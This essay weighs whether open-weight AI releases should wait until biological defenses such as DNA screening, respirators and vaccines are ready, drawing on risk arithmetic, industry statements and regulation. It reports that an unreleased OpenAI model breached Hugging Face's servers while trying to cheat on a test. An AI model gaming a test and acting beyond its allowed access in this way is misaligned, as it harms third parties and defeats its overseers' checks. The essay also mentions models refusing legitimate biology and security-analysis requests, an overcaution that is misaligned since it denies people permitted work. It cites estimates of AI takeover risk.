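Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to AI that finds software flaws and rated the marginal risk of open models as low. Attackers already had automated tools, and the researchers knew of no one who had successfully used an open model this way. Defenders could use the same models and had better access to their own systems than attackers did. The researchers assumed that defenders would keep their access to the best tools and invest in using them. For fake sexual images of real people, however, they found a considerable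 marginal risk using the same method.

For biology, Kapoor and colleagues scored a 2023 paper by Gopal and colleagues rather than working through the risk in the same way. That paper warned that releasing weights could give untrained people access to pandemic viruses. They judged that it identified the threat clearly and partly covered existing defenses, but left out the other four steps. On ease of defense, it proposed legal liability and insurance without evidence that either would work. Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily wrong. They also cite two studies in which language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack, but both tested models that are now several generations old.

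Evidence for step 4 is scarce. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with the tools people already have.

### What delay does to the added risk

Suppose that exposure to a harm is at its full level on the day of release and then halves every h days, as the number of unpatched machines does in the simplest model of software repair. Adding up the exposure over all later days gives

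total exposure = h / ln 2, or about 1.44 × h.

With a half-life of 30 days, the total equals about 43 days of full exposure. With a half-life of two years, it equals about 1,053 days, about 24 times as much.

Slower defense multiplies the added risk from a release by about 24. If a release adds ten expected deaths a day at full exposure, the total rises from about 430 to about 10,500. If it adds one expected death every thousand days, the total rises from 0.04 to about one. A hacking model would have to do about 24 times as much harm per day as a biological model to do the same harm overall.

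Both half-lives are assumptions, and the factor of 24 also assumes that everyone eventually installs the patch. If 9% of machines are never patched, as in Qualys's records, software accumulates about 368 days of full exposure over ten years, compared with 1,020 for biology, and the ratio falls below three. If 9% of people also stayed unprotected, the ratio would be about 3.4.

The formula may also overstate how quickly exposure to biological threats falls. A vaccine against one virus leaves people exposed to the next one a model might help someone make. Exposure would keep halving only if governments kept adding defenses that work against many threats, such as clean air and DNA screening. Without them, the half-life could be much longer than two years.

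Many skeptics think open models add too little risk for slow biological defense to matter. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* argues that the hard limits on biological misuse include hands-on expertise, laboratory access and materials, which a model's text doesn't supply. *Propaganda or Science* gives a hypothetical example in which lack of knowledge makes up only 0.1% of the difficulty, so a model can remove only that 0.1%.

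That calculation adds up the obstacles, but an attacker has to overcome all of them, so the chances multiply. Suppose someone has a 10% chance of working out the science and a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding at everything else. A model that raises the first chance to 50% makes success five times as likely, even though the laboratory work is still by far the harder part. The overall chance rises from one in 100,000 to one in 20,000. That risk is negligible if one person tries, but less so if thousands do.

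### The letter and the reply

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the release prompted an industry campaign to defend open models, while the Trump administration was considering action against them. On July 24 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter signed by 25 companies, according to Lichtenberg (2026). Google and OpenAI signed within days. The version on Microsoft's website, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 200 organizations.

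The signatories argued that open models increase competition, cut costs and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They admitted that a developer loses control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they wrote that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to detect and simulate attacks. They also argued that when more teams have access, more people find and fix flaws, and that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect."

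The argument has a precedent in security, where CISA describes a general consensus among specialists that publishing security tools helps defenders more than it harms them. But the letter never mentions biology. Its case for defense depends on finding flaws and fixing them, and people can't fix a weakness in the human body that way.

Hugging Face, which signed the letter, had just given an example of how open models can help defenders. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company investigated an attack on its servers that month by a swarm of AI agents. Staff needed to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, the open model from Z.ai, on their own machines and finished the analysis in hours instead of the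 usual days. This also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

The attacker was an unreleased OpenAI model trying to cheat on a test. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, calls for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere" in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The case partly supports him, because a closed model did the damage and an open one helped investigate it. But developers of closed models could also give vetted investigators access with fewer restrictions, and Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. The open model also sped up analysis, which is already one of the faster steps in responding to a new disease.

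Amodei answered the letter on July 27 in the statement on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had never called for a ban on open weights and that models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good." He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not prevent attacks, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His greatest worry was that authoritarian governments would build the most powerful AI, whether or not they published it, and his second was that AI would be misused for cyber or biological attacks.

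He agreed with the signatories about competition and customer control, but he did not agree that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that in biology, capable models might let people quickly turn viruses into weapons, while defense would be a "multi-year operational task in the best case."

That phrase overstates the COVID-19 delay in the United States, where half of adults were vaccinated in under a year and a half. It fits low-income countries better, because most people there were still unvaccinated two years after the first vaccines were authorized.

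Amodei proposed tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against companies that copy American models on an industrial scale by training on their answers, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He thought the tests should settle whether open models are more dangerous, and that they would work only if China took part. Such tests would supply much of the missing evidence for step 4, but they can't measure how long a vaccine takes to reach people. Step 5 therefore needs separate evidence from outbreaks, trials and manufacturing.

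Both sides have money at stake. Critics accuse Anthropic of talking down open models to protect itself from cheaper competition, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models. These motives are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't show which side is right.

### Greenblatt's estimate

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, estimated that releasing the weights of some models would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. These are models that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain biological weapons and use them. The estimate is relative to a world where no one publishes such models and closed ones have good safeguards. If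 attackers can easily get around those safeguards, open release adds fewer deaths.

Greenblatt assumed that a pandemic like COVID-19 kills about 30 million people and that open release would raise the yearly chance of one by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of exactly 0.1 percentage points would mean only 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about 0.33 percentage points, or some chance of a much deadlier pandemic. The table shows how expected deaths change with the size of the increase and the number of people a pandemic kills.

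| Added chance of a pandemic each year | Expected deaths a year if it kills 3 million | Expected deaths a year if it kills 30 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 300 | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.33% | About 10,000 | About 100,000 |
| 1% | 30,000 | 300,000 |

Slow defense changes the result by raising the death toll. Faster vaccines and cleaner air could lower it, moving the world from the right-hand column toward the left. The added chance of an attack is much harder to estimate. Greenblatt says it depends heavily on how many at least slightly competent bioterrorists there are, and that publicity about one attack might inspire others. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* explains why that number is probably small: most people don't want to commit terrorism, and those who do rarely have the biological skill. AI could give them some of that skill, but nobody has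 measured how much. A few years without an attack would be little evidence of safety, because even at a risk of 0.33% a year, most decades would pass without one.

Greenblatt valued the deaths at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubted that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights were that large. Yet he thought releasing models this capable was probably justified, because open models make the public more aware of what AI can do and help outside researchers study how to keep AI under control. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and expected AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity.

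With estimates of takeover risk this high, a release needs to reduce the risk only slightly to offset the pandemic deaths it might cause. Twenty percent of eight billion people is 1.6 billion expected deaths from a takeover, and reducing that toll by one part in 16,000 would offset a year of expected pandemic deaths. But a release that slightly increased the toll, for example by helping more developers build powerful systems, would do more harm than good. Someone who thinks a takeover is very unlikely would reach the opposite conclusion from the same pandemic figures.

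One reader objected that safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, developers could publish small models, withhold the largest and preserve most of the research benefit. Greenblatt thinks the research benefit of releasing weights would shrink substantially if companies gave outside researchers better access to closed models.

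He didn't endorse release, which he described as "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain. He wanted developers at least to filter virology out of the training data and press for better DNA screening. He guessed that filtering might cut the risk by a half or two-thirds, and he thought better screening could remove most of it. He also expected open release to become more clearly harmful once models could speed up research into new biological weapons.

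### What restriction would achieve and cost

Open models can help defenders in biology too. Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails* (2026) reports that many researchers think AI tools for biology help defense on balance, because they speed up the design of antitoxins, diagnostic tests and treatments. But design is already the quickest part of making a vaccine like Moderna's, so faster design saves little of the total time.

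Closed models could give the same help if they answered. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander complains about how readily Anthropic's Claude Fable stopped working when he asked it a biology question, though he says it has since improved. A vaccine laboratory could therefore be locked out during an outbreak, much as Hugging Face was during the attack. Developers could prevent this by approving trusted laboratories in advance, but a small laboratory in a poor country might struggle to get approval.

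Another objection is that withholding a model achieves little if someone else releases a similar one. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* warns that fear of open models is helping China gain ground. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) treats this part of marginal risk as a delay that varies by actor. The exposure formula can include a rival release. If an equally capable open model appears six months later and defenses improve at the same pace either way, the first release adds about 168 days of full exposure with a two-year half-life, instead of 1,053. With a 30-day half-life it still adds about 43, because most of the exposure comes early. The ratio of slow-defense to fast-defense exposure therefore falls from 24 to about four. Slow defense matters most when a release would put a model well ahead of every other open one.

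Closed models also fail. Attackers could steal their weights, and Anthropic has already had to ban users who hid the purpose of their biological research. But a closed model with a one in ten chance of leaking has only about a tenth of the expected exposure of published weights. A company can also improve its safeguards after discovering misuse, although this won't affect any copy someone has already made.

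Restricting weights has drawbacks even if it works. Kapoor and colleagues point out that some research on safety and on how models work requires the weights, and that scientists can't repeat an experiment if a company has retired the model they used. Open weights also let people outside a few companies decide what a model may say. The Cato Institute believes that losing innovation and liberty to government restrictions is currently a greater danger than any security risk from open models. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, warns that restrictions may favor large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers.

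Most of these benefits don't require a model that can help make a virus. A rule that restricted only bio-capable models would leave programmers, translators and most scientists free to use other open models. The rule would be more burdensome if the best general models all became bio-capable, because developers would then have to remove the dangerous knowledge or keep their best models closed.

Alexander would rather keep the liberty to release weights and wait. He notes that the median death toll in Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by non-state groups is zero, and he expects AI to make such attacks slightly worse before it makes them catastrophic. A small attack would then frighten governments into banning open weights before a catastrophic one. He concedes that a small attack may not come first, because attacks are so rare and AI is improving so fast. Even if one did, a ban would not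 remove the copies already on people's computers, and a country that only then began building its defenses might need years to finish them.

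## Should open release wait until biological defenses are ready?

A country could also build its defenses before letting developers publish dangerous models. In the strictest version, a developer keeps the weights of a model with dangerous biological capabilities closed until tests show that specific defenses have reached set levels, however long that takes. The developer may still offer the model through its own servers, and models without such capabilities can be released openly at any time.

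### From disclosure deadlines to adaptation buffers

The idea of delaying open release comes from the 90-day disclosure deadline in computer security. In an early forum exchange about open models and biological attacks, one participant suggested a similar delay for models. People whose systems a new model could help attack would get early access and time to fix their weaknesses before its wide release. Another participant agreed in principle but listed what had to come first, including good DNA screening, metagenomic surveillance and much better protective equipment. With these in place, an open model would add little danger, but getting there would take far longer than 90 days.

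In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) distinguish between limiting what AI can do or who can use it and adapting society to AI that has already spread. Adaptation can make a harmful act more difficult, reduce the initial harm or limit the damage that follows. In biology, DNA screening would serve the first purpose, clean air the second and vaccines the third. Bernardi and colleagues argue that a society that adapts well can get more of the benefits of open weights with less of the harm.

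In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner called the time available for this work an adaptation buffer, the period between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability, in which society can prepare. Toner was answering Hendrycks and colleagues, who want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely. She thinks that would fail because any given capability gets cheaper to reproduce, so governments would have to watch more and more people, eventually including anyone with a good gaming computer. She would lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases for a limited time and forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier.

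Toner's buffer runs out even if no one has used it to prepare. A readiness condition would extend it until governments had finished preparing. That would be safer if every developer complied, but much harder to sustain.

### What would count as ready

Outsiders must be able to check whether a defense is ready. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) want Congress to set legal requirements for how much of the country biological monitoring must cover and how quickly it must detect a threat. The table extends that idea to five defenses. Its targets are illustrative, and its times are rough estimates for the United States.

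| Defense | Possible target | Who could check it | Time still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | All suppliers and new synthesizers must screen by law, and they catch nearly all test orders | NIST, by placing unannounced test orders | About two years if Congress acts promptly |
| Surveillance | Metagenomic sequencing covers half the population and reports within three days | An outside laboratory that adds harmless marker sequences to samples | About four years if coverage doubles every year |
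| Respirators | One reusable respirator for each of 50 million essential workers | Auditors who count the stock and test a sample | Two and a half years at 20 million a year |
| Clean air | The most crowded tenth of commercial floor space reaches a set number of equivalent air changes | Building inspectors with instruments | A year or two for filters in most classrooms, more than eight years for far-UVC lamps |
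| Vaccines | Authorization within 100 days and protection for half of adults within 200 | Regulators, through rehearsals | Unknown |

Respirators are the easiest to verify, though auditors would have to return because stocks age and workers change jobs. A test order for DNA also gives a clear result, but inspectors would need to update their tests as AI tools find new ways to disguise a sequence. Clean air is harder to judge because a building could pass its inspection and still protect people poorly. An inspector can measure how fast a lamp or filter removes germs, but the Australian trial in care homes found only a small and uncertain effect on infections.

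Nobody can fully demonstrate a vaccine response without an outbreak. A rehearsal could take a vaccine against a little-studied virus from genetic sequence to early human trials, but it couldn't show that the vaccine prevents disease or that people would accept it. To shorten a real response, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose that major hospitals keep contracts for clinical trials in place between emergencies, and that companies promise laboratories and factories to a national reserve, much as US airlines promise planes to the military. Regulators could check whether those contracts exist, which is easier than predicting how fast the next vaccine will arrive.

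Specialists are still working out what would count as success for biological defenses. RAND's *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* reports on a May 2026 workshop where 15 experts discussed measures of success, resources and likely obstacles for each defense.

The table also leaves out most of the world. Anyone can download open weights, and an outbreak can start in a country with no metagenomic sequencing and few respirators. If developers waited only until the United States was ready, they could publish while most people remained unprotected, but waiting for global readiness could take decades. A compromise, which would need funding, might require early detection in most regions and a stock of respirators and vaccines for countries that can't afford their own.

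Even if every defense passed its test, a release would still do some harm. Suppose biological attacks cause 1,000 expected deaths a year, an open model would triple that number, and better defenses would cut it by two-thirds. With both the model and the defenses, the toll would remain 1,000, but with the defenses alone it would fall to about 333. The release would therefore cause about 667 additional deaths a year, compared with 2,000 if the defenses had not improved. Better measurements can help estimate this harm, but whoever sets the targets still has to decide how much of it the benefits of a release can justify.

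### Defenses that open release weakens

RAND designed its nine-measure strategy for pandemics at least ten times the scale of COVID-19, according to the podcast *RAND's Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026). Three of the measures limit access to dangerous information and AI tools, and one expands screening of products and customers. Three more are meant to deter attackers through early warning, attribution and fast outbreak response. The last two are meant to detect misuse by monitoring how people use AI models and by sharing warning signs among companies and governments.

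Companies' sharing of information matters because each sees only part of an attacker's behavior. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* describes someone who tries several models, approaches several DNA suppliers and buys materials from separate vendors. Each contact may look harmless unless it is seen alongside the others. If that person runs an open model at home, AI companies have no record of that use to share. Publishing a model's weights also lets people bypass any program that limits the model to approved users.

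For example, if five independent layers each stop half of all attempts, one attempt in 32 gets through. Without two of those layers, one in eight does, four times as many. Real layers aren't independent, because an attacker who can defeat one may be able to defeat others. RAND expects material and information controls to work best against people with few resources, and it hopes to deter states by increasing the resources an attack requires or the chance that it will be traced. Still, the remaining defenses have to be stronger if a model is open than if its developer can watch for misuse and cut people off.

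### Months against years

The length of the buffer depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated the gap at about four months, less than the 6 to 12 months that Casper and colleagues cite. Epoch's estimate is for general ability, so the gap in biology could be shorter or longer.

Four months is enough time to patch DNA-screening software, order respirators and let vaccine researchers try out a new model. But mandatory DNA screening would take about two years, and putting far-UVC lamps in the most crowded tenth of commercial buildings would take at least eight. A buffer of a few months can therefore protect people only if most of the slow work is finished before the buffer begins.

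Governments can gain time by acting on forecasts. Toner quotes OpenAI as saying that some of its biology tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. She concluded in 2025 that the buffer for that capability had already begun. Since then, the US government has tightened DNA screening but canceled mRNA vaccine projects, and the president has proposed cuts to genomic surveillance. Mid-2025 models did not clearly help novices in the laboratory, so OpenAI's warning may have come before the danger, when a warning is most useful, but governments made little use of it.

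Developers probably can't withhold a capability until the slowest defenses are ready. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the cost. If costs kept falling at that rate, a model that takes $100 million to train today would take $1 million in four years and $10,000 in eight. One company's claim is weak evidence for a long-term trend, but even at half that rate the cost would fall to $1 million in eight years. Rules would then have to bind many small groups instead of a few large companies.

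Delaying open release by two years looks more realistic. In that time, Congress could make DNA screening universal, and manufacturers producing 20 million respirators a year could supply 40 million of the 50 million. Clean air and faster vaccines would still be unfinished, but defenses would be much better when the first model was released than they are today.

### What American, European and Chinese rules require

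The main rules in all three places apply to the model or its developer, and none makes release depend on the state of biological defenses. The Belfer Center, the Harvard institute that published *Deterrence by Resilience*, finds that the United States has no comprehensive federal system for reviewing models before release or requiring outside audits. An executive order of June 2026 lets developers give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before release. According to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, this review is voluntary and covers only cybersecurity.

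California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model helps someone make biological weapons, and to issue a report when they release a new model. The law treats letting others copy or modify a model as deployment, so it covers open weights. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, but the law sets no level of biological capability at which a release becomes illegal. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, builds on California's approach.

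The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring a biological test. Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must evaluate the models, probe them for weaknesses, reduce any risks they find and report serious incidents. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some documentation duties unless their models pose systemic risk. A voluntary code of practice lists biological weapons among the dangers developers should assess. The European Commission has also proposed a Biotech Act, under which an advisory group would monitor biological AI models and alert EU institutions to serious risks.

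China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment for certain services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt developers that don't offer such a service, so publishing weights for download doesn't by itself appear to require an assessment. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in 2025, names help with biological weapons as one of AI's dangers, but it is guidance rather than law.

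The American and European rules rely heavily on how much computing a developer used. California's law applies above 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵. DeepSeek built R1 on a base model with 37 billion active parameters, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. By the common rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, that training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one. European regulators can still classify a model below the threshold as risky, but only if they notice it. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want biological rules to cover models below the general computing threshold if their skills or training data warrant it.

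### Alternatives to waiting

A developer could publish a model after removing dangerous biology from its training data, although this method is unproven for large models. Most developers of specialized biological models have not tried it or any other safeguard. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite a review of about 370 such models, in which fewer than 3% of the accompanying publications documented any safeguards, such as safety tests, access controls or data filtering.

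Filtering would also protect for longer if attackers couldn't easily find the removed data elsewhere. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) quotes RAND's Steph Guerra, who wants legitimate scientists to have tiered access to the datasets that are most easily misused. The National Institutes of Health already does something similar for human genetic data. A committee approves access to sensitive datasets, and researchers can use the riskiest data only on cloud computers. Axios notes that new limits could slow research, since much of biology depends on open data.

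Another option is to keep the weights closed and give vetted researchers access to the model. In May 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, a model for drug discovery and other life sciences, along with a program that sponsors its use by approved biodefense organizations, the US government and its allies. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues suggest that AI companies run such a program together. Approved scientists could start work on defenses at once. But a company would decide who qualifies, and the scientists couldn't do research that requires the weights.

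Defenders could also get early access for a fixed period before open release, much as they did with Mythos. This period would be long enough for quick repairs, such as patches to DNA-screening software, but not for vaccine trials.

A capability threshold is simpler than a readiness condition because officials need to judge only the model. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues would require biological tests before release for any model that crosses a defined threshold, and new tests after major updates. In *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense calls for secure facilities to evaluate open-weight and specialized biological models before deployment. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness based on demonstrated safety and the risks of the particular setting.

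A fixed threshold, however, stays the same whether or not the world has clean air and fast vaccines, so it may allow a release too early or forbid one forever. Regulators could combine the two approaches by using capability tests to decide which models must wait and progress on defenses to decide how long.

### Objections to a readiness condition

One developer's decision to wait achieves little if others release their models. Suppose five developers could release a bio-capable model, and each independently has a 30% chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 83%. It falls to 76% if one developer promises to wait, and to 30% if four do. A rule that open release must wait for biological defenses therefore needs support from nearly all capable developers, including those in China.

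Goldsmith, a specialist in AI governance at the University of Technology Sydney, argues that both the United States and China would benefit from cooperating on open biological models. This is plausible because neither country could keep a pandemic confined to the other. Enforcing an agreement would be harder. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that nuclear nonproliferation required inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was enforceable partly because weapons depend on enriched uranium. Copied model weights would be much harder for inspectors to find than a uranium plant. The two governments could more easily agree on tests before release than on tracking down weights afterward.

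Officials may also never declare the defenses ready. An official who approves a release will be blamed if an attack follows, but few people will notice the research and products lost to another year of testing. Legislators could reduce this problem by setting the targets in advance and adding an expiry date, after which a developer could publish unless the government showed a specific danger. That would turn the condition back into something like Toner's buffer, with a known length. It would also give governments a deadline, though the model could be released if they missed it.

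Users would meanwhile have to go without open models because of their governments' failures. A hospital that wants to run a capable model on its own computers can't make Congress pass a DNA-screening law, and neither can most developers. But governments aren't the only ones responsible. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could each contribute to an attack. Large developers could also pay for some of the defenses. For example, the biggest AI companies could together afford the $1.5 billion for essential workers' respirators, and they would have a reason to contribute if they wanted to release their models sooner.

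Finally, most of these defenses are worth building whatever developers release, because they would also help against natural pandemics and older kinds of bioweapons, which War on the Rocks compares to the near-term risk from AI. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people. This is a good reason not to make the defenses wait for an agreement about open models. Tying the two together could also lead opponents of AI regulation to see a respirator stockpile as part of it and oppose both. Governments can fund the stockpile now and decide separately how long a particular model should stay closed, based on which defenses they have built by then.
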